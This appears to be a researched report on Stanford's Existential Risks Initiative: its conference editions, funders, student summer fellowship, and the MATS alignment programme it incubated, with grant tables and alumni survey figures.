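# The Stanford Existential Risks Conference and the recruitment of students into existential risk work

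## What is the Stanford Existential Risks Conference, and whom was it meant for?

The Stanford Existential Risks Conference is a recurring meeting about threats to human survival. Its speakers mostly discuss artificial intelligence, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration of Stanford faculty and students, first held it online in April 2021 and later brought it to the Stanford campus. In 2025 and 2026 it was a one-day event called a symposium. SERI is part of the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC).

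An existential risk (x-risk) is a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy its future potential. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term that also includes worldwide disasters from which people might recover, though SERI's founders did not distinguish between the two in their early descriptions. Stephen Luby, the epidemiologist who co-directs SERI, explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) that in the worst outcomes short of extinction, humanity would lose its science and art and most people would be illiterate, "with no hope of recovery". COVID-19 was not an existential risk in this sense.

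Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways to do the most good and act on them, often through their choice of career. Field-building means increasing the number and skill of the people working on a problem. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, presents the initiative (SERI) as building the field in two ways, by making existential risk an academic discipline and by creating a "talent pipeline" of students who go on to work on it. A conference can serve the first aim by having scholars present papers to one another, and the second by introducing newcomers to people who might hire and fund them. The Stanford organisers changed the mix of the two over the years.

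### How SERI began

SERI grew out of an undergraduate course. In the summer of 2017, Luby wrote to Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science whom Stanford had just hired, and proposed that they teach a class on human extinction. The two had never met, but Edwards accepted within half an hour. They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). Each student researched and described one threat, then worked out how to reduce it. Edwards had expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about AI that might match human intelligence and destroy mankind, as he recalled in Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

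By its second year the course had about 100 students and had attracted outside interest. Luby told The Stanford Daily that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had contacted him, and that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had also approached him. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was then president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. The newspaper later added a correction saying that Jeyapragasan had not connected the two professors with Open Philanthropy's money. Students and a funder therefore seem to have separately approached two professors whose class was already popular.

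SERI launched publicly on 15 May 2020. Its partners were CISAC, Stanford's programme in Science, Technology and Society, Stanford Global Health and the local EA community. Luby and Edwards co-led it. About 20 undergraduates took part, some alumni of the course and some from Stanford EA, and their first project was a paid summer research programme.

CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* (2023) gives 2019 as the founding year, whereas Founders Pledge gives 2020. Most likely, CISAC counts from the first course or the first grant, both in 2019, and everyone else counts from the launch.

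### Who paid, and for what

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied most of the money. It made its largest award in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* (2021). It later gave a second round of fellowship money, recorded in its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022), and an unrestricted gift, recorded in its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*. Some of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles spending that universities find awkward.

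Two technology entrepreneurs, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of advisers helps donors divide their money. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) list the recommended amounts, though the fund warned that logistics might stop some grants from going through. The remaining donor was the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that makes mostly small grants and explains them at length, in this case in *May 2021* (2021).

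| Date | Funder | Sum | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Student education about global catastrophic risks, including student research and a speaker series |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn and McCaleb, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $69,000 and $56,000 | General support |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 over two years | Student education, including fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support |
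| March 2021 | Open Philanthropy, to BERI | $210,000 | Stipends for the summer fellowship |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund, via BERI | $60,000 | General support, including a spring conference |
| First half of 2021 | Tallinn and McCaleb, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $333,000 and $14,000 | General support of BERI's collaboration with SERI |
| May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $9,931 | Copies of *The Precipice* for conference attendees |
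| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy, to BERI | $400,000 | The summer fellowship |
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $630,000 | General support |

These grants total about $3.5 million, 85% of it from Open Philanthropy. Only two of them, both small, had the conference among their stated purposes. The large grants were for educating students, and the January 2021 one explicitly listed "career development opportunities". The main funder was therefore paying for field-building, and SERI ran the conference as one of several activities under a general budget.

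Ozzie Gooen, who wrote up the Long-Term Future Fund's grant, called it "a fairly easy bet to make". Stanford's EA community had a good history, people close to it gave "glowing reviews", and SERI was busy and had senior mentors. Gooen also thought well of BERI, since the most prestigious universities often have the most restrictive rules on spending. Open Philanthropy was already funding SERI, but Open Philanthropy and BERI both wanted SERI to have a wider range of funders. Gooen mainly questioned whether the Long-Term Future Fund would really add that variety, since it could easily have deferred to Open Philanthropy on which groups deserved money. The write-up is fairly thin evidence of SERI's quality, because the referees were insiders and the conference had not yet taken place when the fund paid out on 2 April 2021.

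Public records give two different sums for the grant to distribute *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Open Philanthropy lists "up to $24,000", while Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Distribution of The Precipice* (2021) lists $9,931. The two descriptions are otherwise almost identical and mention the same earlier grant. A second grant's description would probably mention the first, as Open Philanthropy's other descriptions of SERI grants mention earlier ones. So this is almost certainly one grant, with $24,000 as the ceiling and $9,931 as the amount that SERI claimed back.

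### The editions, 2021 to 2026

The first conference ran online on 17 and 18 April 2021. It was free, and the application took about five minutes. The speakers included Ord, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. The organisers said they wanted to bring together "the academic and professional communities" working on these risks, and they were especially keen to have faculty, professionals, and students "highly motivated to pursue careers mitigating existential risks". Besides talks, they offered one-to-one networking for mentors and mentees, funders and grantees, and employers and potential employees. Accepted attendees could also receive a free copy of Ord's book.

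Jeyapragasan advertised this edition on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and then asked readers there to suggest questions for the speakers, according to the list of posts in EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. A few months later, in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), Jeyapragasan wrote that universities mattered because no other place had such a high concentration of people with the talent, drive and "career flexibility" to work on the world's most pressing problems.

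The second edition, on 26 and 27 February 2022, was again virtual and free. Russell returned, and the other headline speakers were the philosopher Will MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. SERI published two notices with much the same text but different descriptions of the intended audience. One described the conference as chiefly for faculty, graduate students and professionals already in fields connected with existential risk, with some places reserved for others, such as undergraduates, who already knew the subject well. The other, which Jeyapragasan posted on the EA Forum, described it as for faculty, students and professionals "currently or planning on working" in those fields.

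The words "or planning on" let in people who had not yet started. The rest of Jeyapragasan's notice fits that reading. It advertised "career/internship/funding opportunities" and a showcase of ways to get involved, and it offered mentorship and recommended connections to selected attendees who filled in the form in more detail. It isn't clear whether SERI changed its mind between the two notices or was writing for two sets of readers.

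The third edition, from 20 to 22 April 2023, looked much more like an academic conference. It had a day of in-person sessions, broadcast online, and a morning of remote presentations. Its theme was how one risk can amplify or diminish another, and how several can cascade. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* (2023) advertised more than 40 speakers and panellists presenting papers, as well as keynotes from Luby, Edwards, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and others. The programme also included the ethics of "radical longtermism". Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Attendance was free, but SERI could not pay for travel.

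SERI later published the conference proceedings, with Edwards and the SERI researcher Trond Undheim among the academic editors. They included Yang and Sandberg's *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) and papers on biosecurity teaching, the resilience of a society's sources of knowledge, and food after a nuclear war. In the last of these, Florian Jehn pointed out that cutting fertiliser pollution today could leave survivors with poorer soil in a nuclear winter.

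In CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, SERI scholar Dan Zimmer noted criticism that the study of existential risk had narrow philosophical and methodological foundations. To address this, SERI invited work to the conference from a wider range of disciplines and institutions than such gatherings usually attract. Zimmer argued that choices about human survival should not be left to a "small, homogenous group of self-appointed specialists". This kind of field-building changes who counts as a scholar of the subject but does little to move students into jobs.

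The 2024 edition is the least documented. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) lists its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* on its website, but the entry gives no date, topics or intended audience.

On 4 April 2025 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) held a one-day symposium on the risks that arise where global problems meet the policies meant to solve them. It took place at Stanford's Bechtel Conference Center and was free to the first 180 people to register, with a live stream for everyone else. The planned speakers were experts from across the Bay Area. SERI's announcement mentioned interdisciplinary discussion and "policies and solutions", but not careers, internships or funding (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2025).

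The symposium of 3 April 2026 kept the same format, with emerging technologies as its theme. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) lists mostly professors and security specialists on the programme, including Russell and Gottemoeller again, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, the nuclear scholar Scott Sagan, and people from RAND and from biosecurity organisations. The organisers gave students the lunch hour for posters and club tables, and advertised it as a first chance to see student research.

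### Did recruitment give way to scholarship?

The description "from student-run to faculty-led" is largely right but too neat. Luby and Edwards led SERI from the start, and faculty came first in the organisers' 2021 list of people they wanted. Jeyapragasan, whom the student newspaper placed in the class of 2020, had probably graduated before the first conference. The record indicates that an organiser from the student EA movement publicised the first two editions in terms of careers, and that from 2023 the visible organisers were professional staff and scholars, who wrote about papers, disciplines and policy.

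The 2023 staff weren't all academics. BERI's deputy director, elizabethcooper, was helping SERI produce that year's conference and announced it on the EA Forum. When a reader asked whether it would suit students planning a career in the area, Cooper said it would, because the sessions would expose them to many ideas without requiring much technical knowledge. Almost anyone could join online, but in-person places went preferentially to people with a track record across several risks, so students were welcome mostly as an audience.

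The sources give only Zimmer's scholarly reason for this. The collapse of FTX in November 2022, nine months after Bankman-Fried appeared on the speakers' list, might explain it, though the organisers' account of the 2023 conference doesn't mention the collapse. A change of personnel is another possible explanation.

SERI as a whole also remained interested in students' careers. In announcing the 2023 conference, CISAC still listed "professional pathways" for students and faculty among SERI's goals, and Open Philanthropy categorized the $630,000 it gave later that year as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Luby Lab's more recent *Existential Risks* puts academic scholarship first in describing SERI, but Luby's group also wants to find "tractable pathways" for students to reduce these risks. The main such pathway was the summer fellowship, not the conference.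 SERI offered the fellowship again for 2026, and CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* (2026) shows 164 active applications.

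## How was a student supposed to get from the conference to a career?

A student was supposed to meet the subject in a course or reading group, attend the conference, talk one to one with somebody who already worked on existential risk, spend a summer doing research under a mentor, and then find a job or go on to further study. SERI's organisers described most of these steps and some of the links between them, but the full sequence is a reconstruction from their posts, advertisements and dates.

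By 2022 Jeyapragasan was SERI's programme director and only full-time employee. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, Jeyapragasan was most excited about improving "infrastructure for the pipeline" from a student's first interest in existential risk to full-time work on it. Students worried about human extinction had far fewer resources than aspiring software engineers, who can find standard textbooks, interview practice and internships, including a few designed for first-year students. This was one of the main reasons SERI started the summer fellowship.

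Jeyapragasan described the conference separately, as an educational and networking event for a wider public. SERI offered attendees career advice from 80,000 Hours and a copy of *The Precipice* as next steps. Jeyapragasan did not mention the fellowship there.

In August 2021 Jeyapragasan wrote out Stanford EA's pipeline step by step. New members took an introductory discussion course, then a more advanced one or a place on the organising team. After that came career planning, reading groups and many conversations with experienced members, and finally a seat on the group's board. The pipeline didn't include the conference, although Jeyapragasan had helped to run that year's four months earlier.

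### Why students, and why careers?

According to the August 2021 post, Stanford EA seemed to get the most sign-ups for its introductory course when it advertised career planning and mentorship. Appeals for donations did worse. Jeyapragasan suggested that many students have little money, or feel that they do, and that giving raises awkward questions about how rich people came by their wealth and who should decide where it goes. Above all, students are already wondering what to do with their lives, and Jeyapragasan thought universities gave them woefully little help. This is an organiser's impression, without figures, but it explains why SERI wrote so much about careers in its early conference notices.

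This also helps explain why Jeyapragasan valued students' "career flexibility" so highly. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that some had no plans at all, which made them more open to trying one out.

The most ambitious part of the argument was that an organiser could probably add a second useful career to the world in far less time than their own would take. A career lasts about 80,000 hours. If persuading somebody else to move into more valuable work took 1,000 hours, to use an illustrative figure, the organiser would add the second career in an eightieth of the time.

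That arithmetic depends on two conditions: the recruit would not have made the same move anyway, which Jeyapragasan did specify, and the recruit is roughly as good at the work as the organiser would have been. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, also raised the worry that people might have crowded into organising student groups when they could have contributed in other ways. Jeyapragasan replied by pointing to field-building outside student groups, such as courses on a single risk and better mentorship, which is close to what SERI was trying to do.

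Jeyapragasan also placed great importance on personal contact. Stanford EA first ran its introductory course as one weekly discussion for 15 to 20 people, with free food. Only one of them became more involved, largely through a friendship with an organiser. The group then switched to two to five participants per organiser. Attendance improved, and more people did the reading. Jeyapragasan favoured recurring programmes over single events, so a large online conference fits this strategy only if it produces many small conversations or leads people to join a longer programme.

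### What the courses taught

*Preventing Human Extinction*, a syllabus by Edwards and Luby (2020), sets out 19 lectures. Pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI got two each. The others mostly covered how to think about such threats: why people find extinction hard to take seriously, why forecasting is so difficult, how complex systems change, and whether it matters if humans die out sooner or later.

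Luby taught the AI lectures, which covered the risks of narrow systems, the prospects for general and superintelligent ones, whether an AI can have goals, and why people might get little chance to learn from their mistakes with a superintelligence. Students read parts of physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, along with articles on autonomous weapons and China's ambitions in AI.

Written work counted for 60% of the grade. It was a single project done in stages, from an annotated bibliography to a final paper, which was decent practice for proposing a summer research project. The syllabus has little on careers. The closest topic is the last lecture, "Personal pathways", which had no assigned reading.

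Students could also take the course to meet a first-year requirement. Jeyapragasan believed it had the highest enrolment of any course in that programme for two years. Students who wanted to study the subject further could choose "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", a new track within the Science, Technology and Society major that The Stanford Daily described as a spin-off from the class.

AI has since taken over much of the teaching. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* lists four courses taught by its professors and postdoctoral researchers, and three of them are about AI:

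- Introduction to AI Safety, taught by Max Lamparth, covers research on making AI systems reliable and on understanding how they work internally. Some knowledge of machine learning helps but isn't required.
- Introduction to AI Governance, also Lamparth's, examines rules at the level of organisations, countries and the world, and asks whether today's technology makes them feasible.
- Technology, Agency, and Power, taught by Anna Ferl, draws on the social study of science to ask who holds power when people and "intelligent" machines work together.

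Edwards and Luby still teach the fourth, Preventing Human Extinction, and SERI recommends further Stanford courses on biosecurity, AI law and nuclear strategy.

Reading groups were a less formal way into the field. Founders Pledge lists four, on *The Precipice*, AI safety, biosecurity, and existential risk and the social sciences. Jeyapragasan, posting as kuhanj in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*, recalled opening the *Precipice* group to people outside Stanford. They made up more than half of the participants and kept the meetings going as attendance fell.

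According to the same post, the organisers gave an introductory talk on effective altruism twice, to about 50 students on average, and used it to advertise their discussion courses. The conference could have led students into longer programmes in the same way.

It is doubtful, though, that students would have taken a course before going to the conference. Edwards and Luby teach theirs in the spring quarter, and in 2020 the first lecture was on 6 April, so a student would barely have started when the April conferences of later years took place. Going from the course to the conference would usually have meant waiting a year, and the organisers don't seem to have described that step.

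### How the conference introduced people to one another

SERI did a good deal to get strangers talking at the first two editions. Entry was free, and by 2022 the application form took about three minutes. SERI could hardly have selected strictly with so short a form, but it did learn something about who was coming. *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, Jeyapragasan's notice for the first edition, asked readers to invite friends and colleagues who would be a good fit, and in 2022 SERI had a separate referral form. Referrals are an easy way to find suitable people, though they favour those who already know somebody in the field.

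Accepted attendees got a link to an online platform where they could message one another and arrange meetings. Mentors, funders and employers could use it to find the people they wanted. The 2021 notice also advertised "exclusive roundtable discussions". Newcomers could study the free book afterwards.

In 2022, SERI offered mentorship and recommended contacts to selected attendees. This is the part of the conference that looks most like recruitment, because the organisers would pick out certain people and help them individually.

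A well-timed meeting changed Jeyapragasan's own career. In 2019 Jeyapragasan went to a retreat for student organisers in place of another member of Stanford EA, who could not attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the retreat, and Jeyapragasan learned there that it paid people to organise local groups, then successfully applied. Until then Jeyapragasan had been heading for research and hadn't considered this kind of work as a career.

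The matchmaking seems to have been limited to the two online editions. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *2023 Stanford Existential Risks Conference* (2023) invited people to sign up and "network with like-minded individuals", but did not mention mentors or employers. The notice for the *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* offered "informal networking".

### The summer fellowship

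The fellowship was a much bigger commitment for students than the conference. SERI paid them to spend ten weeks on a research project with a mentor. Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the program, described the aim as matching "promising students with mentors". Early projects included a study of the nuclear hotline and forecasts of how quickly AI might take off.

| Summer | Place | Who could apply | Size | Stipend | Applications closed | Conference that year |
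| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Remote | Stanford students | 10 to 20 projects planned | $7,500 | Not known | None |
| 2021 | Remote | Anyone | About 70 places | Not known | 21 April | 17–18 April |
| 2022 | Berkeley and remote | Anyone, but international applicants only remotely | About 325 applicants, 33 participants | $7,500 | 17 April | 26–27 February |
| 2025 | Not stated | Stanford students | Not known | Not known | 15 April | 4 April |
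| 2026 | Stanford campus | Stanford students | 164 active applications | $8,000 | 21 March | 3 April |

Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that in the first year scores of students sent in detailed applications, most often about climate change. SERI could not fund them all, but students it turned down could still do part-time projects or attend its speaker series.

SERI opened the programme to people worldwide in 2021, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, was not running its own fellowship that summer. The institute's staff helped with SERI's instead. In *Summer Research Internship* (2021), Jeyapragasan explained that junior researchers had few such opportunities that summer.

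In an undated guide, *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) asked applicants for a proposal of fewer than 500 words, with a research question, a method, an argument that the project would reduce existential risk, and their main doubts about the project. The guide probably dates from the 2021 round, because it links to project ideas from 2020 and SERI did not require a proposal in 2022.

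A topic needed more than a connection to a dangerous subject. The guide listed the effect of climate change on health in California as a poor topic and the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering as a good one. It also told applicants to read earlier research before settling on a question, and recommended *The Precipice* for more depth. That book, which the conference gave away, was therefore useful preparation for the fellowship, whether or not SERI intended this.

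For 2022 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI, 2022) announced an in-person programme in Berkeley, mainly for undergraduates and graduate students. Most applicants could expect to spend one to four hours on the form, and SERI then interviewed candidates. About one applicant in ten took part. Despite the move to Berkeley, the organisers recorded 12 fellows there and 21 working remotely. The same record elsewhere lists 11 and 17, probably because some of the details date from the start of the summer.

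By 2025, only Stanford students could apply for the summer fellowship, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. The 2026 round also required full-time attendance on campus, and CISAC promised weekly seminars, social events and a workspace. Someone in Brazil or Poland who heard about SERI through a livestream could no longer join the fellowship unless they enrolled at Stanford.

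### Did the conference feed the fellowship?

The best evidence that it did comes from 2021. Jeyapragasan advertised the fellowship on the EA Forum on 16 April, the day before the conference, and wrote that SERI had extended the deadline to the 21st "due to our conference this weekend". The organisers may have wanted to give attendees time to apply, or they may just as easily have been too busy with the conference to deal with applications.

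Anyone who first heard of the fellowship at the conference had about three days after it ended to apply. That was enough for a student who already had a project in mind, but very little for a newcomer who was supposed to read the existing research first. The fellowship also had too few places to be the next step for most attendees, since SERI had room for about 70 fellows and the conference drew more than 1,000 people by the organisers' count.

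The connection looks weaker in 2022. SERI had advertised internship opportunities at its February conference, but it announced its own fellowship on 1 April, almost five weeks after the conference ended. The organisers later listed the EA Forum, two effective altruism conferences (EAG London and EAGx Boston) and individual outreach as the places they had advertised it, but not their own conference. CHERI, a Swiss programme similar to SERI's, named the SERI conference among its recruiting channels. It had 21 participants that summer, from about 80 applicants.

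These lists came from the organisers and may well be incomplete. One of CHERI's organisers pointed out afterwards that it had also advertised in Swiss university newsletters, which its list left out. SERI's list doesn't mention the conference, but some fellows may still have come from it. The "individual outreach" on the list could have included messages to people from the conference.

Most of CHERI's applicants who were new to existential risk came through the newsletters. Applicants from the SERI conference probably already knew more about the subject, though CHERI gave no breakdown by channel.

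The timing was better in 2025, when the symposium took place 11 days before the fellowship deadline. But the symposium was for experts and the public from across the Bay Area, and only the Stanford students among them could apply. The 2026 symposium took place 13 days after applications closed, too late to recruit fellows for that summer. At best it could interest students in applying the following year.

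By 2026, students may have been going from the fellowship to the symposium instead of the reverse. That year's fellows had to finish with a poster and a presentation, and the symposium had room for student posters. SERI may have come to use the symposium as a place for students to present research they had already done. Neither announcement mentions the connection, so this is a guess based on the matching formats.

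### From a summer project to a job

SERI offered less help with the last step, finding a job or a place on a graduate programme. Fellows left with a piece of research, some contacts and a mentor who knew their work. In 2022 Jeyapragasan still listed career advising and more formal mentorship as things SERI might add. Founders Pledge expected any results to take years, since an undergraduate who became interested through SERI might not be in a position to do much for a long time. From late 2021, students who wanted to do technical research on AI had another option in MATS, which SERI started to pair new alignment researchers with mentors.

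## How did MATS grow out of SERI, and did the conference supply its students?

SERI started MATS in autumn 2021 as a small paid trial. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop organised it, and Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was the only mentor. The three announced the programme that December in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021), using the usernames ozhang, evhub and Victor W. They wanted to increase the number of people working on "alignment theory".

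AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about that problem from first principles instead of running experiments. One of their examples was a paper by Hubinger and others on how training could produce a system with its own goals.

The trial took ten hours a week for six weeks. Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, and then each wrote a clearer and fuller version of an earlier piece of research, usually an online post. The organisers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these in December and asked readers for feedback. Hubinger judged each version to decide who would go on to two months of original research on a problem from Hubinger's list. Those who did well might be able to continue.

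Ryan Kidd, a participant who now co-directs MATS, recalled in a 2026 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety that the first cohort had five people. The organisers expected at least twice as many posts, so five is probably the number who reached the research stage.

### Where the scholars came from

MATS recruited its first scholars from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on the risks of advanced AI run by EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in England. Zhang and colleagues asked the course's discussion leaders to recommend promising participants, then interviewed those participants. Kidd confirmed that the whole first cohort came from the course.

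The organisers did not mention the Stanford conference, held six months earlier, or SERI's own summer fellowship. They looked elsewhere, probably because a discussion leader who had talked about alignment with someone every week knew much more about that person's ability than SERI could learn from a short conference application.

They also described MATS as a bridge between finishing a reading group like the Cambridge one and working on alignment part-time or full-time. Jeyapragasan had wanted the same kind of pipeline for existential risk in general, but the MATS pipeline started with the Cambridge course.

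Kidd's own route had little to do with Stanford. Kidd ran a university EA group in Australia for three or four years, finished a physics doctorate, took the Cambridge course and joined the trial from there.

From 2022, anyone could apply to MATS. For the second and third cohorts, the organisers ideally wanted applicants who understood the field as well as someone who had completed the Cambridge course. For the fourth, in summer 2023, Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) lists advertising on Twitter, on the video channels of the AI safety educator Rob Miles and to AI safety student groups, but again not at the conference.

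There is no evidence so far that anyone went from the conference or the summer fellowship into MATS. The MATS website profiles 13 alumni, several from the SERI years, and none mentions the conference or the fellowship. But these are short testimonials meant to attract applicants, and few people would bring up a free online conference years later. Some overlap is quite likely, since in 2021 the conference, the fellowship and the Cambridge course all drew on the same fairly small community. Even so, someone who attended the conference might have found MATS through the course.

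An extra good applicant from the conference would also mostly have taken somebody else's place, because MATS was short of both money and mentors' time and turned away good candidates. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that 461 people applied that summer and MATS accepted 69 for a month of training, of whom 60 went on to do research under 15 mentors.

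The exception would be an outstanding applicant, because the MATS team believed that a few of the most promising scholars would account for most of the programme's impact. But a student conference was not an obvious place to find them. Only about a third of that summer's scholars were students, and almost a quarter had or were pursuing a doctorate.

### What SERI did contribute

SERI's clearest contribution to MATS was the organisers. Zhang and Warlop had both worked on SERI's summer research programmes and hackathons. In the August 2021 post on running SERI, Jeyapragasan credited someone named only as "Oliver", almost certainly Zhang, with overhauling its onboarding and running much of that year's summer fellowship. Within a few months of that summer, Zhang was running MATS on a similar plan, with paid participants, a mentor and a fixed period of research.

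MATS also used SERI's name and its working arrangements with BERI and Open Philanthropy. Zhang and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy for a grant and thanked a BERI employee for help with the financial logistics. Three organisers without an institution could perhaps have found the money, but they would have needed somebody to receive it and pay the participants.

Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* makes a grander claim, that Jeyapragasan and members of the group founded SERI and "incubated MATS". The page is unfinished, with several alumni listed as "Alumni Name", so it isn't a very reliable historical record. But "incubated" is a fair word, because SERI started the programme, with Hubinger's teaching and Cambridge's recommendations, and other people soon took it over.

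The handover began during the first programme, when Kidd visited Berkeley and gave the organisers a list of recommendations. They invited Kidd to help run the second. Zhang then left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, while Warlop stayed for one more programme. Christian Smith joined soon afterwards as Kidd's co-director.

### How the money grew

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first programme, and five months later it gave more than five times as much for the second. The later grants also paid for offices and operations in London, where Conjecture, an AI company, hosted some scholars as they continued their research. AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people enter the field, became the other main recipient.

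| Cohort | Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, winter 2021–22 | BERI | $195,000 |
| Second, summer 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 |
| Probably second, London extension | Conjecture | $457,380 |
| Third, winter 2022–23 | BERI | $2,047,268 |
| Third, winter 2022–23 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 |
| Third, London extension | Conjecture | $245,000 |
| Fourth, summer 2023 | BERI | $428,942 |
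| Fourth, summer 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 |
| Total | | $7,160,557 |

Open Philanthropy's first London grant was most likely for the second cohort. *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) doesn't specify the cohort, but the grant described in *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) was explicitly for the third.

The third cohort was by far the most expensive. Open Philanthropy gave BERI twice as much for it as for the second cohort, and also gave AI Safety Support $1.5 million toward it. The two grants for the fourth cohort come to about $28,000 for each of the 60 scholars who did research.

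The grants for MATS, which began as a SERI side project, came to $7.2 million in under two years, more than twice the roughly $3.0 million that Open Philanthropy gave for SERI's other work over four years. SERI appears as a partner in the description of every grant in the table, but none of that money went to Stanford. BERI received about half, AI Safety Support most of the rest, and Conjecture a tenth.

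Kidd attributed much of the growth to how MATS chose its mentors. Kidd studied how Open Philanthropy decided what research to fund, then set up a selection committee of the kind of experts it would consult. Open Philanthropy liked the system and increased its funding. Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, worried that MATS was choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd disagreed, but accepted that in the early days MATS had talked more with the grantmakers about which research they wanted to support. MATS's new leaders created the committee themselves rather than inheriting it from SERI.

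### When MATS separated from SERI

MATS probably separated from SERI between June and October 2023. In April the organisers were still advertising the *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*. The BERI grant for that cohort, which Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) dates to June, was still for a collaboration with SERI. By 21 October, according to Kidd's list of EA Forum posts, the call for the next programme was titled "Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24!", without "SERI". In December Rocket and colleagues described MATS as "formerly SERI MATS".

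The funder's descriptions changed at about the same time. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $2.6 million for MATS. It described the programme as a collaboration with AI Safety Support, both for this grant and for its $732,631 grant to AI Safety Support for the winter programme, and did not mention SERI in either description. MATS later became an independent charity. These dates come from names and grants, so the working relationship with SERI may have ended earlier. The organisers gave no reason for the change.

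The organisers had deliberately focused the research on theory in 2021, but by the end of 2023 the MATS team described the programme as principally for "prosaic" alignment, which means work on AI systems built much like today's. A third of that summer's final projects involved testing models or demonstrating dangerous behaviour, and a fifth were attempts to work out what happens inside them. The programme has since dropped "theory" from its name, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

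### What became of the alumni

MATS currently reports on its website that 80% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that it has trained more than 527 people since late 2021. The website gives no sample or response rate for the 80% figure and doesn't define working in the field. In *Apply to MATS 9.0* (2025), the same percentage covered only alumni who had finished before 2025. MATS dropped that restriction in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

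MATS may have arrived at the figure by looking people up, since it said in 2024 that it was checking where each of its alumni worked. Without the method, it is hard to know how MATS counted people who were studying, between grants or impossible to trace.

MATS's latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. MATS did not publish a response rate, but it had trained roughly 450 people by then, so probably a little over a quarter answered. Respondents reported their own employer, publications and funding. In every cohort for which MATS gives results, at least 83% of respondents worked for an AI safety organisation.

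MATS warned that the replies came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and suggested treating the results as an upper bound. The analysis is also rather careless. Its written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", which is lower than the figures in its own table. In one group, all four people are counted as working both for an AI safety organisation and for a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI). Either the categories overlap or the responses were miscoded.

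The larger problem for judging SERI is that 96 of the 106 respondents in the breakdown by cohort last attended after summer 2023, the final programme under SERI's name. The other ten last attended that summer.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), an earlier survey by MATS, is much better for this purpose because it covers exactly the four SERI-era cohorts. It had 72 respondents, 46% of those eligible. MATS counted 78% of respondents as working in the field, made up of 49% who were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research is not necessarily a paid job. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety positions and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

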